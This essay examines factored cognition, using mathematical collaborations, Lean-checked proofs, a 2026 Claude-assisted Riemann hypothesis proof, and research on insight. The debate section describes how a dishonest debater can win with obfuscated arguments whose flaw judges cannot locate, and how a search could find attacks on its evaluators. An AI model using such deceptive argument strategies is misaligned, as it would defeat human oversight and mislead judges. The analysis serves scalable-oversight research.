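In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the symmetries of a cube. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, mostly between 1955 and 2004, in several hundred papers totaling more than 10,000 pages. Reading it at an hour a page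 would take five years of full-time work.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups divides well because mathematicians could suppose that the list of simple groups was incomplete and study the smallest one missing. Every smaller simple group would then be on the list, so each mathematician could use the list when studying the parts of the missing group, without waiting for anyone else to finish. Daniel Gorenstein, who had worked on the subject for years, set out a 16-step plan for the rest of the proof in 1972, and other specialists carried out most of it within about a decade.

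Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. One case, the "quasithin" groups, depended on a manuscript of about 800 pages that Geoffrey Mason never published. The manuscript had gaps, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, with a new treatment of more than 1,200 pages. Gorenstein had been like a worker near the top of a tree of sub-questions who is told that one further down is settled and has no time to read the answer.

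A smaller gap came from one wrong number. The classification needed the size of the Schur multiplier of a group called M22, which limits the ways a larger group can be built around it. Two mathematicians published the answer 3 and later corrected it to 6, but in 1979 Pierre Mazet showed that it was 12. Because of the mistake, the classification had missed a case, which Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon didn't deal with until 2008. A single number is about as simple an interface as two parts of a proof can have, which made it easy to use, but the people using it couldn't tell from the number alone that it was wrong.

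So mathematicians can together produce a proof too large for almost any of them to know in full. But each of them was a specialist who could spend years on one piece, and people who knew the field well divided the work. Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons began a new, more unified version partly so that others could learn the proof while the people who wrote it were still around to explain it. Ten volumes had appeared by 2023, but the new version wasn't finished.

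### How many people were in Polymath

In January 2009 the British mathematician Tim Gowers asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a mathematical problem together without any of them having to think very hard. He asked participants to post small, half-formed ideas instead of working them out in private. This was quite close to factored cognition, except that everyone could see everything.

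The first problem was to find an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. In terms of noughts and crosses, the theorem is that if the board has enough dimensions, you can't fill even a small fixed fraction of its cells without completing a line. After 37 days, Gowers announced that the group had probably succeeded. By then, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, totalling some 170,000 words.

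Far fewer people than that did most of the work. Gowers had hoped for dozens of regular contributors and ended up with a handful, all of whom he already knew. Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, who analysed the project in 2011, found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, although nearly everyone contributed something influential. Reading 170,000 words at an ordinary 250 words a minute takes more than 11 hours, and mathematics takes much longer. The regulars could follow the discussion because they read it as it grew, but someone who arrived in the fifth week with 15 minutes to spare would have had little chance of catching up.

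A later Polymath project divided the work much more cleanly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. His proof had three parts. The first produced a number describing how evenly primes are spread among certain sequences. The second used that number to calculate how many offsets the third needed, where an offset is a distance from some starting number n. The third was a search for a set of that many offsets in as narrow a range as possible.

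The set mustn't have an obvious obstacle. The offsets 0, 2 and 4 don't work, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3, but 0, 2 and 6 do. Anyone with a computer could search for narrow sets like this without knowing how Zhang had used them, and people did. Others improved the first two parts. Zhang had needed 3,500,000 offsets, but the group needed only 632 and found a set of that size that was 4,680 wide, which reduced the gap from 70 million to 4,680.

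Then James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, found a different way to do the second part and brought the gap down to 600. Terence Tao, a leader of the project, independently had the same idea at about the same time. The group adopted the new method and reached 246. Dividing the problem worked very well for improving each part of Zhang's argument, but the idea that changed how the parts worked came from two people who each understood the whole argument. A tree of workers would also have needed a way to come up with that idea. This is only one example, though, and both Maynard and Tao had followed the group's progress closely.

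### Lemmas that nobody has to trust

In both projects people had to trust each other's work or read it. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, largely removes that need. A contributor writes a proof in enough detail for Lean's kernel to check. The kernel is a small program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules. Once the kernel accepts a lemma, other people can use it knowing only its statement. They can even build on a lemma that has no proof yet, because Lean allows the author to write `sorry` in place of the proof and tracks everything that depends on it. This is much like asking a sub-question and carrying on with the rest of the work.

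In December 2020, Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, challenged Lean's users to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved in a new approach to analysis. He wasn't entirely sure the proof was right, and he doubted that anyone else had gone through the details. Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers in a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They wrote a "blueprint" that broke the proof into lemmas and listed which other lemmas each one needed. They finished checking the most delicate part in about six months and the whole theorem in July 2022.

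Scholze wrote afterwards that he had hardly been able to hold all the objects of the proof in his head at once. Commelin told him that he had formalised the central part while seeing only one or two steps ahead, with Lean keeping track of the goal. This is good evidence that working through a proof can require much less context than finding it did. However, Commelin could follow Scholze's written argument and ask him about it, so he wasn't quite working alone with a few lines. Scholze also gained a better idea of what made his proof work, so dividing the checking helped him understand it.

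The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in September 2024, is closer to Ought's tree. It concerned operations that combine two things into one, as addition does, and the laws that such operations may obey. The commutative law, x ∗ y = y ∗ x, is one of these. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for every ordered pair, whether the first implies the second. That makes

4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942

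questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports on a group that settled all of them, with proofs by people and computers that Lean then checked.

For instance, an operation on two elements, 0 and 1, is enough to show that the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law. Suppose 1 ∗ 1 = 0 and every other product is 1. The order of the elements doesn't matter, so the operation is commutative. But (0 ∗ 0) ∗ 1 = 1 ∗ 1 = 0, whereas 0 ∗ (0 ∗ 1) = 0 ∗ 1 = 1, so it isn't associative. Anyone can submit a table like this, and others can check it without knowing who submitted it or how they found it.

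Computers quickly settled most of the project's 22 million yes-or-no questions, but some of the others took months and needed new constructions from people who knew the subject well. The project started with those questions already separated, so nobody had to do the hardest part of factored cognition, which is working out the sub-questions.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the numbers at which the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

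The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. They had checked that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Only the first check takes a mathematician's judgement, and experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib; computers did the other checks. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein describes his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A second, independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

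The work of checking this proof divides about as well as any work could. The proof came in 175,187 files averaging about 100 lines each, and Ought's tree of 1,010,101 workers could give every file to five different people. It's doubtful that anyone could check 100 lines of dense Lean by hand in 15 minutes, but the job hardly needs a person.

This does not show that Alpöge and Claude found the proof in pieces of 100 lines. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge describes a long collaboration. He had the two of them try to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simpler "toy setting", and guided them to the situation corresponding to that setting. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

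His example of what Claude contributed shows roughly how large its steps were. An older argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so he and Claude were looking at chains of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one mathematical setting to another, as a substitute. For a sum over primes of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum of length 1,000,000 would need a chain of 1,000. The suggestion is short, but it makes sense only to someone who already knows why a chain might replace the repeated zeros.

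Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, observed that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to have needed its human guide's expertise. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the magazine's comparison with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, goes further and argues that current AI couldn't have produced the proof alone. He may be right, but Alpöge's account describes only the guided attempt, so it can't show whether AI would have failed without a guide.

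The accounts from the first week give neither the number of agents nor how much text each could see at once. The proof would be one of the best arguments for the hypothesis if thousands of agents with short contexts did the work after Alpöge set the direction, but it would count for much less if a few agents with very long contexts did it. Maier adds that Alpöge, who chose the direction, hasn't mastered large parts of the argument himself, which fits the idea of a group that understands its work in layers.

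### Small cuts and one rewrite

The attempts to shorten the proof come closer to a test of dividing mathematical work, because people made them in public. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, tracked the line counts for the first week. Contributors from the Lean community each changed a small part of the code, and together they cut it from 17.5 million lines to 13.7 million. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. Dehaye puts the readable edition at 478,000 lines, and Rubinstein puts it at about 300,000. A more compact edition had 76,000.

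Contributors then worked on the readable edition. By 27 November they had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the edition was still about 480,000 lines long, and the number of declarations behind the final theorem had fallen by only 1.5 percent. Dehaye thinks the effort was stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the edition slightly worse or no better, and only a bigger change would help.

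The compact edition has 794 files, far fewer than before, but they still average about 96 lines. Sernau's team seems to have found a way to need less mathematics, which nobody could have seen by looking at one file at a time.

There are good reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Two days isn't long for a plateau, and Anthropic had far more computing power than the volunteers. Dehaye was also working on his own shorter version when the rewrite appeared. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the rewrite was organised, so a team of agents with short contexts may have done much of it. But the volunteers had plenty to cut. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge himself bet that most of the proof was unnecessary. He also admitted that the written version was about 60,000 pages long, and that his earlier figure of more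 than 250,000 was a joke.

Writing the proof for people to read has gone more slowly. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide to the simplest case within two days. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen smaller statements in classical language and proves none of them outright. The guide is a good decomposition because a mathematician could work on any one of the statements separately. But a proof can be complete in Lean while the version people can follow still has large gaps.

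Sometimes the written and formal versions aren't the same proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, didn't correspond to the written one. In such a case, a computer's acceptance of the formal proof doesn't show that the written argument is correct. When Alpöge used Claude to write a paper of nearly 100 pages about six-dimensional spheres, the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was very poorly written.

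### What Thurston thought was missing from proofs

Mathematicians' wish for more than a certificate fits the views of William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he objects to the idea that mathematicians advance human understanding just by proving theorems. People who work with computers, he writes, find that they usually want understanding and not "some collection of 'answers'". In his view, mathematicians' knowledge of a subject exists mainly in their minds and in the community of people who think about it, and the written documents only support it.

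He gave the derivative as an example. You can think of it as the slope of a curve, as a speed, as a rule for manipulating symbols, or as what you see when you look at a function under stronger and stronger microscopes. The formal definition is the same for all of these, and a person who knows only the definition will miss most of the ways to use it. He also thought two specialists can explain in a few minutes of conversation what takes hours to extract from a paper, because they draw, gesture and adjust to what the other already knows.

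As a young man, Thurston solved a string of problems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His results spread without the thinking behind them, and within a few years the field had nearly emptied. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) treats this as a case of a wider problem, that mathematicians choose what to work on partly because they expect a "contact of minds" with an audience. When Thurston later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people to think as he did, and this time the field grew.

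That later work is also why he wrote the essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained that his main result there was "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who cite the essay often forget he was defending himself. Jaffe and Quinn replied, in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, that he was a mathematician of extraordinary power who should be careful about generalising from his own experience to other people's needs. Someone less gifted may need the written details much more. They have a point, but it bears more on how much should be written down than on whether writing is enough.

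A more recent result about the zeta function fits Thurston's description well. According to Quanta Magazine, James Maynard explained the number theory to Larry Guth, an expert in a different field, over lunch and gave him a test case to try. Guth worked on it on and off for a few years and found that his own techniques failed, but he kept thinking about it. After the two got back in touch, they had their result in a few months. Maynard's explanation could fit into one or two of Ought's sessions, and he could have written the test case down, but it would be harder to replace Guth's years of thinking with short sessions.

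If Thurston is right, workers who exchange only text will pass on results more easily than ways of thinking. This is less of a problem at the start for copies of one person, since they all think about derivatives in the same ways. It becomes a problem when the project needs a new way of thinking, because some worker would have to develop it and then teach it to the others within 15 minutes. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) takes up a related point from the essay, that mathematicians often have a feeling for whether something is true long before they can prove it, and work downwards from there. A tree also works from the top down, but the person at the top has only 15 minutes to develop that feeling.

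But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against the strongest version of Thurston's view. "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding", he wrote in 2010 on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow (quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, 2019). Sixteen years later, the Riemann hypothesis had a correct proof that, as Maier notes, nobody could explain from beginning to end. Alpöge had part of the understanding it took to find the proof, and the rest was either in Claude or in no one. So a proof can be found without any human understanding the whole of it. That supports the broad hypothesis more than the substantive one, which requires workers to understand their own steps.

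### Fields without a kernel

Wentworth thinks good ways to divide a problem are scarce, but even he would be much more optimistic about factored cognition for mathematics than for anything that involves the real world. A theorem is an unusually good interface because its statement contains everything a user needs, including all the conditions under which it holds, and it doesn't become false when somebody uses it for a new purpose. By contrast, "this supplier is reliable" may be true for ordinary orders but false for an important one.

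Exact checking also stops the rare mistakes in a large tree from spreading, because whoever writes a false lemma finds out at once and tries again. A persuasive argument does not help a false lemma pass the check, so Wentworth's worry about persuasive mistakes mostly disappears.

Checking proofs is less help in finding them, though, because Lean also accepts correctly proved lemmas that don't help prove the theorem. A worker who proves a lemma learns that her proof is correct, but not whether the lemma is needed.

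People disagree about how far the recent successes will extend beyond mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that AI's ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

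Yudkowsky's condition is about testing the final result, but a divided project also needs a way to test each step. Lean checks every lemma separately, while most fields that have tests at all can test only the finished product. If a hundred workers design a laser and it doesn't work, they can't tell from the failure which of them was wrong. Software is in between, since programmers can test each part, but the program can still do something its owner didn't want even if every part passes. A legal brief has no test until a judge reads it, and the judge's decision depends on much besides the brief.

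The classification of finite simple groups gives a better idea of what to expect in such fields, because people built it before they could practically check it by computer. The mathematicians involved were experts who agreed on what counted as a proof, and they still took 21 years after the announcement to close the largest gap. Lawyers and engineers usually agree less on what counts as proof. Jaffe and Quinn suggested that Thurston's analysis might apply better to sciences other than mathematics, where the tools for establishing reliability are much weaker. In those sciences, a reader often has to judge a result by asking the person who produced it how they got it, but in Ought's version that person left after 15 minutes.

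## Whether sudden insight can be replaced by search and checking

Some ideas arrive without any steps that a worker could write down. During the First World War, P. C. Mahalanobis read a magazine puzzle to his friend Srinivasa Ramanujan, then at Cambridge. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, and the numbers on one side of house x have the same sum as the numbers on the other. The street has 50 to 500 houses, and the reader has to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a fraction nested inside other fractions, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, "the answer came to my mind".

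On a street with eight houses, the answer is house 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 and 7 + 8 both make 15. In general, the houses to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2. Two such sides plus x itself make x², so

x² = n(n + 1)/2

Substituting m for 2n + 1 and y for 2x turns this into m² − 2y² = 1, an example of Pell's equation. Its solutions come from the continued fraction for √2. Cutting that off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every other fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation, with m as the numerator and y as the denominator. The fraction 17/12 gives the street with eight houses, and 577/408 gives the puzzle's answer, 288 houses and x = 204.

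Someone who had worked with Pell's equation for years might see all this within a minute. Bruce Berndt, who spent decades proving the results in Ramanujan's notebooks, thinks Ramanujan worked out his results step by step like anyone else.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré describes a slower case in *Science and Method* (1908). He had spent weeks on a new class of functions, which he defined using transformations of the form z → (az + b)/(cz + d). Then he went on a geological excursion and stopped thinking about them. As he put his foot on the step of a bus, he realized that the transformations he had used were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain, carried on with his conversation, and checked the idea when he got home.

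Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) asks whether an unlimited tree of ordinary reasoners could match an AI that proved theorems the way Ramanujan did. Zhu thinks people who spell out their reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, and mathematicians have confirmed nearly all of his roughly 3,900. But Zhu sees no reason to expect that people reasoning this way could come up with such results themselves.

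A commenter under the post guessed that the tree would have to work out why the AI works and then reason in the same way. They worried that this could take far more work than the AI's own thinking. If the work of understanding a computation grew with the square of its length, for example, a computation of a billion steps would take 10¹⁸ steps to understand. Christiano had assumed that the tree would need only a small multiple of the AI's work. Another commenter suggested that the tree could reject whatever it can't understand with that much work, but it might then have to reject insights like Ramanujan's.

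### One good idea in a million

In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano proposed a way to do without sudden insight. A group collects a huge number of proposals of the kind people might make, evaluates each one, and keeps the best. This doesn't require anyone to know where good ideas come from, as long as people occasionally have one and the group can recognise it.

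Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the idea. The chance of getting it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

which reaches 50 percent after about 693,000 attempts and 95 percent after about 3 million. At 15 minutes each, 3 million attempts take 750,000 hours, or 375 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. That is expensive, but within reach of a large organisation, and much easier for a machine.

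The number grows much faster if a problem needs several such ideas and nobody can tell that one is good until the others are in place:

| Ideas needed | Average attempts if workers can check each idea alone | Average attempts if workers can check only the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 1 trillion |
| 3 | 3 million | 10¹⁸ |

A trillion attempts would take 125 million working years, so it matters a great deal whether workers can recognise progress before the problem is solved.

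A one-in-a-million chance may also be optimistic. If a formula has 30 symbols and each could be any of 20, there are about 10³⁹ possibilities. People don't write formulas at random, so their chances are better than one in 10³⁹, but nobody knows by how much. If the idea depends on a concept that no worker has, the chance could be practically zero.

The house puzzle suits search well because there are only 451 values of n to try, and a worker can test each by checking whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square. If the group also searches shorter streets, it finds that x can be 1, 6, 35 or 204. Somebody may then notice that 35 is 6 × 6 − 1 and that 204 is 6 × 35 − 6, and guess a rule for all streets. The group would then have most of what Ramanujan saw, without needing a sudden insight.

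A group might also have reached Poincaré's idea without a million attempts, by listing 1,000 branches of mathematics and asking a specialist in each whether the transformations looked familiar. But someone would have had to think of asking that, and the specialists would have had to draw on years of study.

One commenter objected that you can't always list every possible solution for the workers to try, especially when a solution involves continuous quantities. Christiano answered that the workers could pick solutions at random. He met the complaint that brute force is too slow with his usual answer, that a trained model will replace the tree, so a larger search mainly requires extra rounds of training.

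That answer depends on the model learning to predict what the search would find. It can do this if good proposals share patterns, as good moves in Go do, but not if they are as unrelated as the combinations of different safes. If training succeeds, the model will have an intuition of its own, which may be as hard to put into words as Ramanujan's.

### Recognising the good idea

Poincaré thought that insight involved a kind of search. He believed the unconscious mind forms many combinations of ideas, and that those that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty become conscious. He also admitted that the feeling of certainty that comes with an insight had sometimes misled him. If he was right, search could replace much of what happens in a flash of insight, but a group working in short steps would still need a more reliable way to select promising combinations than his sense of beauty.

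Suppose the group has a million proposals, one of them good, and its evaluators always recognise a good one but wrongly accept 1 percent of the bad ones. After one check, they will have accepted about 10,000 bad proposals along with the good one. If every proposal must pass three independent checks with that error rate, only about one bad proposal will remain. But if one proposal in 10,000 fools every evaluator, about 100 bad ones will survive any number of checks.

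Christiano acknowledged that a powerful search might find an attack on the evaluators instead of a solution. He replied that evaluation can be much larger than the search, with a tree of workers examining each proposal. He thought the interesting question was whether evaluation itself can be divided among workers who each take in very little information. A computer can check the proofs that AI has found, but people have to judge the arguments for most plans and theories.

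### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, worked with Christiano on debate, a method in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person decides who wins. Debate also relies on decomposition, but the debaters repeatedly choose one sub-question they disagree about, rather than answering them all, until they reach something the judge can settle. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that when people played the debaters, the dishonest one could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and think it may limit amplification as well as debate.

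A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves remainder 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ = 16,384 by 15 leaves remainder 4, so 15 isn't prime, and you can show this without finding 3 or 5. A similar test shows that RSA-2048 isn't prime, though nobody has published its factors.

The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, since knowing that would help her factor the number. If they divide the range further, almost every piece contains no factor, so the judge will almost always check a true claim. The dishonest debater can also say that the proof behind the honest debater's primality test has a mistake, but that she doesn't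 know where. If each argument has a million steps and the bad one has a single false step, checking 1,000 of its steps at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would be a problem, because a judge can see that a short proof is easier to check than a claim about enormous factors. But as far as they could tell, debaters could construct arguments much harder to distinguish from honest ones for every physics question they studied, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

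In this strategy, the debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim implies her answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. Even if her answer is wrong, she has about a 97 percent chance of reaching a true claim within five rounds. One of her earlier inferences is then mistaken, but she may not know which.

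Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. One had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims all being true, and a judge gives each a 96 percent chance, she should give the conclusion only 29 percent. Even an honest expert may have to build an argument that doesn't match how she reached her answer, because she used shortcuts she can't justify to a layperson. A debater like Ramanujan might have to defend a formula using steps he had never taken, and the judge could reasonably remain unconvinced.

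Barnes and Christiano conclude that a group can trust an argument if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. A search for insights would therefore have to discard some good ideas or accept some bad ones, even if every worker were honest and competent at her own step.

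### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that is meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into sub-claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim where Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

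Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw among ten further sub-claims, he'll be off by about 0.01 in the next round. The protocol rewards Alice in proportion to Bob's error, so her reward is very small, though she would probably have won in the older kind of debate.

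But Bob can also give low probabilities to the sub-claims of a true argument. Alice can be sure of winning with a true argument only if small errors in the sub-claims can't easily change its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. A July 2026 revision corrected this definition after an error in the original invalidated the main theorem. The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice has only unstable arguments for it.

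Bob may also need a lot of computation. The bound on how much he needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a sub-claim to dispute. Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption isn't justified, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of her supporting papers at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single lie could change the answer, and Bob might have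 to check all 50 to find it.

In the first case ρ is 4. If an argument has three levels, with each claim splitting into 99 sub-claims and a ρ of 4 at every level, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching a lie in each debate. Over about 300 debates, he would catch it 99 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's judgements and no information about how they reach them.

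This helps with ideas supported by many independent lines of evidence, but not with an argument in which every step is essential, because ρ then equals the number of sub-claims and Bob saves nothing. Mathematicians can give such an argument to a proof checker, but most other fields have nothing comparable.

### What a break does

Poincaré's idea came after he had put the problem aside, and psychologists call such a break incubation. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that breaks help. They help more on tasks that require many different ideas than on verbal or visual insight puzzles, and more when people have worked on the problem for longer beforehand. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* reports that the average benefit across the 117 studies was 0.29 standard deviations, and that people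 gained most if they did something undemanding during the break. With a benefit of that size, a typical person who takes a break does better than about 61 percent of those who don't.

This is a difficulty for workers who leave after 15 minutes if the mind keeps working on the problem during a break. But *Creativity*, a review of the research on incubation, points out that people may instead relax, or forget the wrong idea they were stuck on. In that case, a new worker might do even better than a rested one, because she never had the wrong idea, as long as the notes don't give it to her. The group could show some workers only the original question and let others read what their predecessors tried.

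Both explanations could account for the benefit of longer preparation. Someone who has worked on a problem for longer has given her unconscious mind more material, but she may also be more firmly stuck, and so have more to gain from a break. Experimenters could test the explanations by comparing people who return after a break with newcomers who read their notes.

Many insights come without a break from the problem. *The Penny Drops*, a study of cryptic crosswords, describes earlier research in which highly skilled anagram solvers said that 47 percent of their solutions had simply popped into their heads. Another 27 percent came suddenly after some failed attempts, and only 26 percent came from a step-by-step search. Such an insight fits easily into one worker's turn, as Ramanujan's answer to the house puzzle would have. The worker must already have the skill but doesn't have to explain it.

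### Whether writing gets in the way

Everything that workers pass to each other has to be in words, and finding the words might interfere with insight. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, interrupted people working on insight puzzles and asked some of them to describe their strategies. Those people then solved fewer puzzles than people who had done something unrelated during the interruption. In another experiment, thinking aloud made people worse at insight puzzles but had no effect on other problems. The researchers propose that talking draws attention to thoughts that are easy to express, and away from less accessible memories that might contain the answer.

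Later results on thinking aloud conflict. *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025) reviews several of them. In 2010, Kenneth Gilhooly and colleagues found that thinking aloud affected insight problems no differently from others, though it tended to hurt on spatial problems and help on verbal ones. Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg found no harm from it in 2013. In 2015, Linden Ball and colleagues found that people who thought aloud were slower to reach solutions but had solved about as many problems by the end.

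Macchi and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 120 students. Half got an insight problem, and half got a puzzle in which letters stand for digits. Some had to explain what they were doing and got a reminder whenever they were silent for more than 15 seconds. Talking made the students significantly worse at the insight problem and much better at the letter puzzle. The experiment used only one problem of each kind, though, so the difference could come from something peculiar to those two problems.

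If talking does harm insight, the group can avoid much of the damage by letting each worker think in silence and write only at the end. A supervisor who wants to see every step would then have less to read, so making reasoning easy to inspect may conflict with making it good. For ordinary step-by-step work, the letter puzzle suggests that explaining each step could instead make workers better at it.

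Schooler's interrupted solvers are closer to a worker who has to write a handover note while she is still stuck. But they had to return to the same puzzle themselves, whereas she leaves it to someone else. The main risk is therefore that her note spoils the next worker's chance of an insight by directing that worker's attention to whatever was easiest to put into words. None of these experiments had one person write the notes and another carry on from them.

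## Whether long serial reasoning survives being cut into turns

Good handover notes matter most when each step of a job depends on the one before, as in a long calculation. Extra workers can't speed up such a job, but one worker can sometimes stop partway and let another carry on. People sometimes overlook this and conclude that the work can't be divided at all. In *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, Rivest (2019) jokingly asks whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months. Pregnancy can't be sped up or handed over, but the puzzle he uses the joke to introduce can be handed over partway, even though extra workers can't speed it up.

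Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, set a puzzle in 1999 in which you start with 2, square it, keep only the remainder after dividing by a large number n, and repeat. With n = 253, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36. As far as anyone knows, adding more people won't help you finish sooner. You can skip ahead if you know the prime factors of n (here 11 and 23), as the puzzle's author did. But even without the factors, a newcomer who receives the number 81 can continue without knowing where it came from.

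The real puzzle needed roughly 80 trillion squarings. According to ScienceBlogs' *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017), Rivest estimated that this would take 35 years, with the work moved to a new computer every year, or 34 handovers in all. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished 15 years early. His computation took three years and three months, and a second team with specialised hardware needed two months. Both did each squaring faster but still had to do them in order.

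### What extra workers can't speed up

Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went on managing data, and that these seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it to a third. Extra processors could therefore make a job at most five to seven times faster. His paper contains no equations, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl’s Law*, gives the formula that now carries his name. If a share s of the work is serial and N workers divide the rest,

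speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of the work is serial, 100 workers finish it about nine times faster than one, and adding more workers can never make it more than ten times faster. With that serial share, a job that would take one person 126 years would take Ought's tree of a million workers more than 12 years.

John Gustafson timed three physics problems on a computer with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work was serial, so the formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. He reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 because his group had enlarged the problems to suit the machine, and the serial part hardly grew. A tree of workers can benefit in the same way if it uses its extra members to check more evidence or compare more plans, but this doesn't help when the answer depends on one long derivation.

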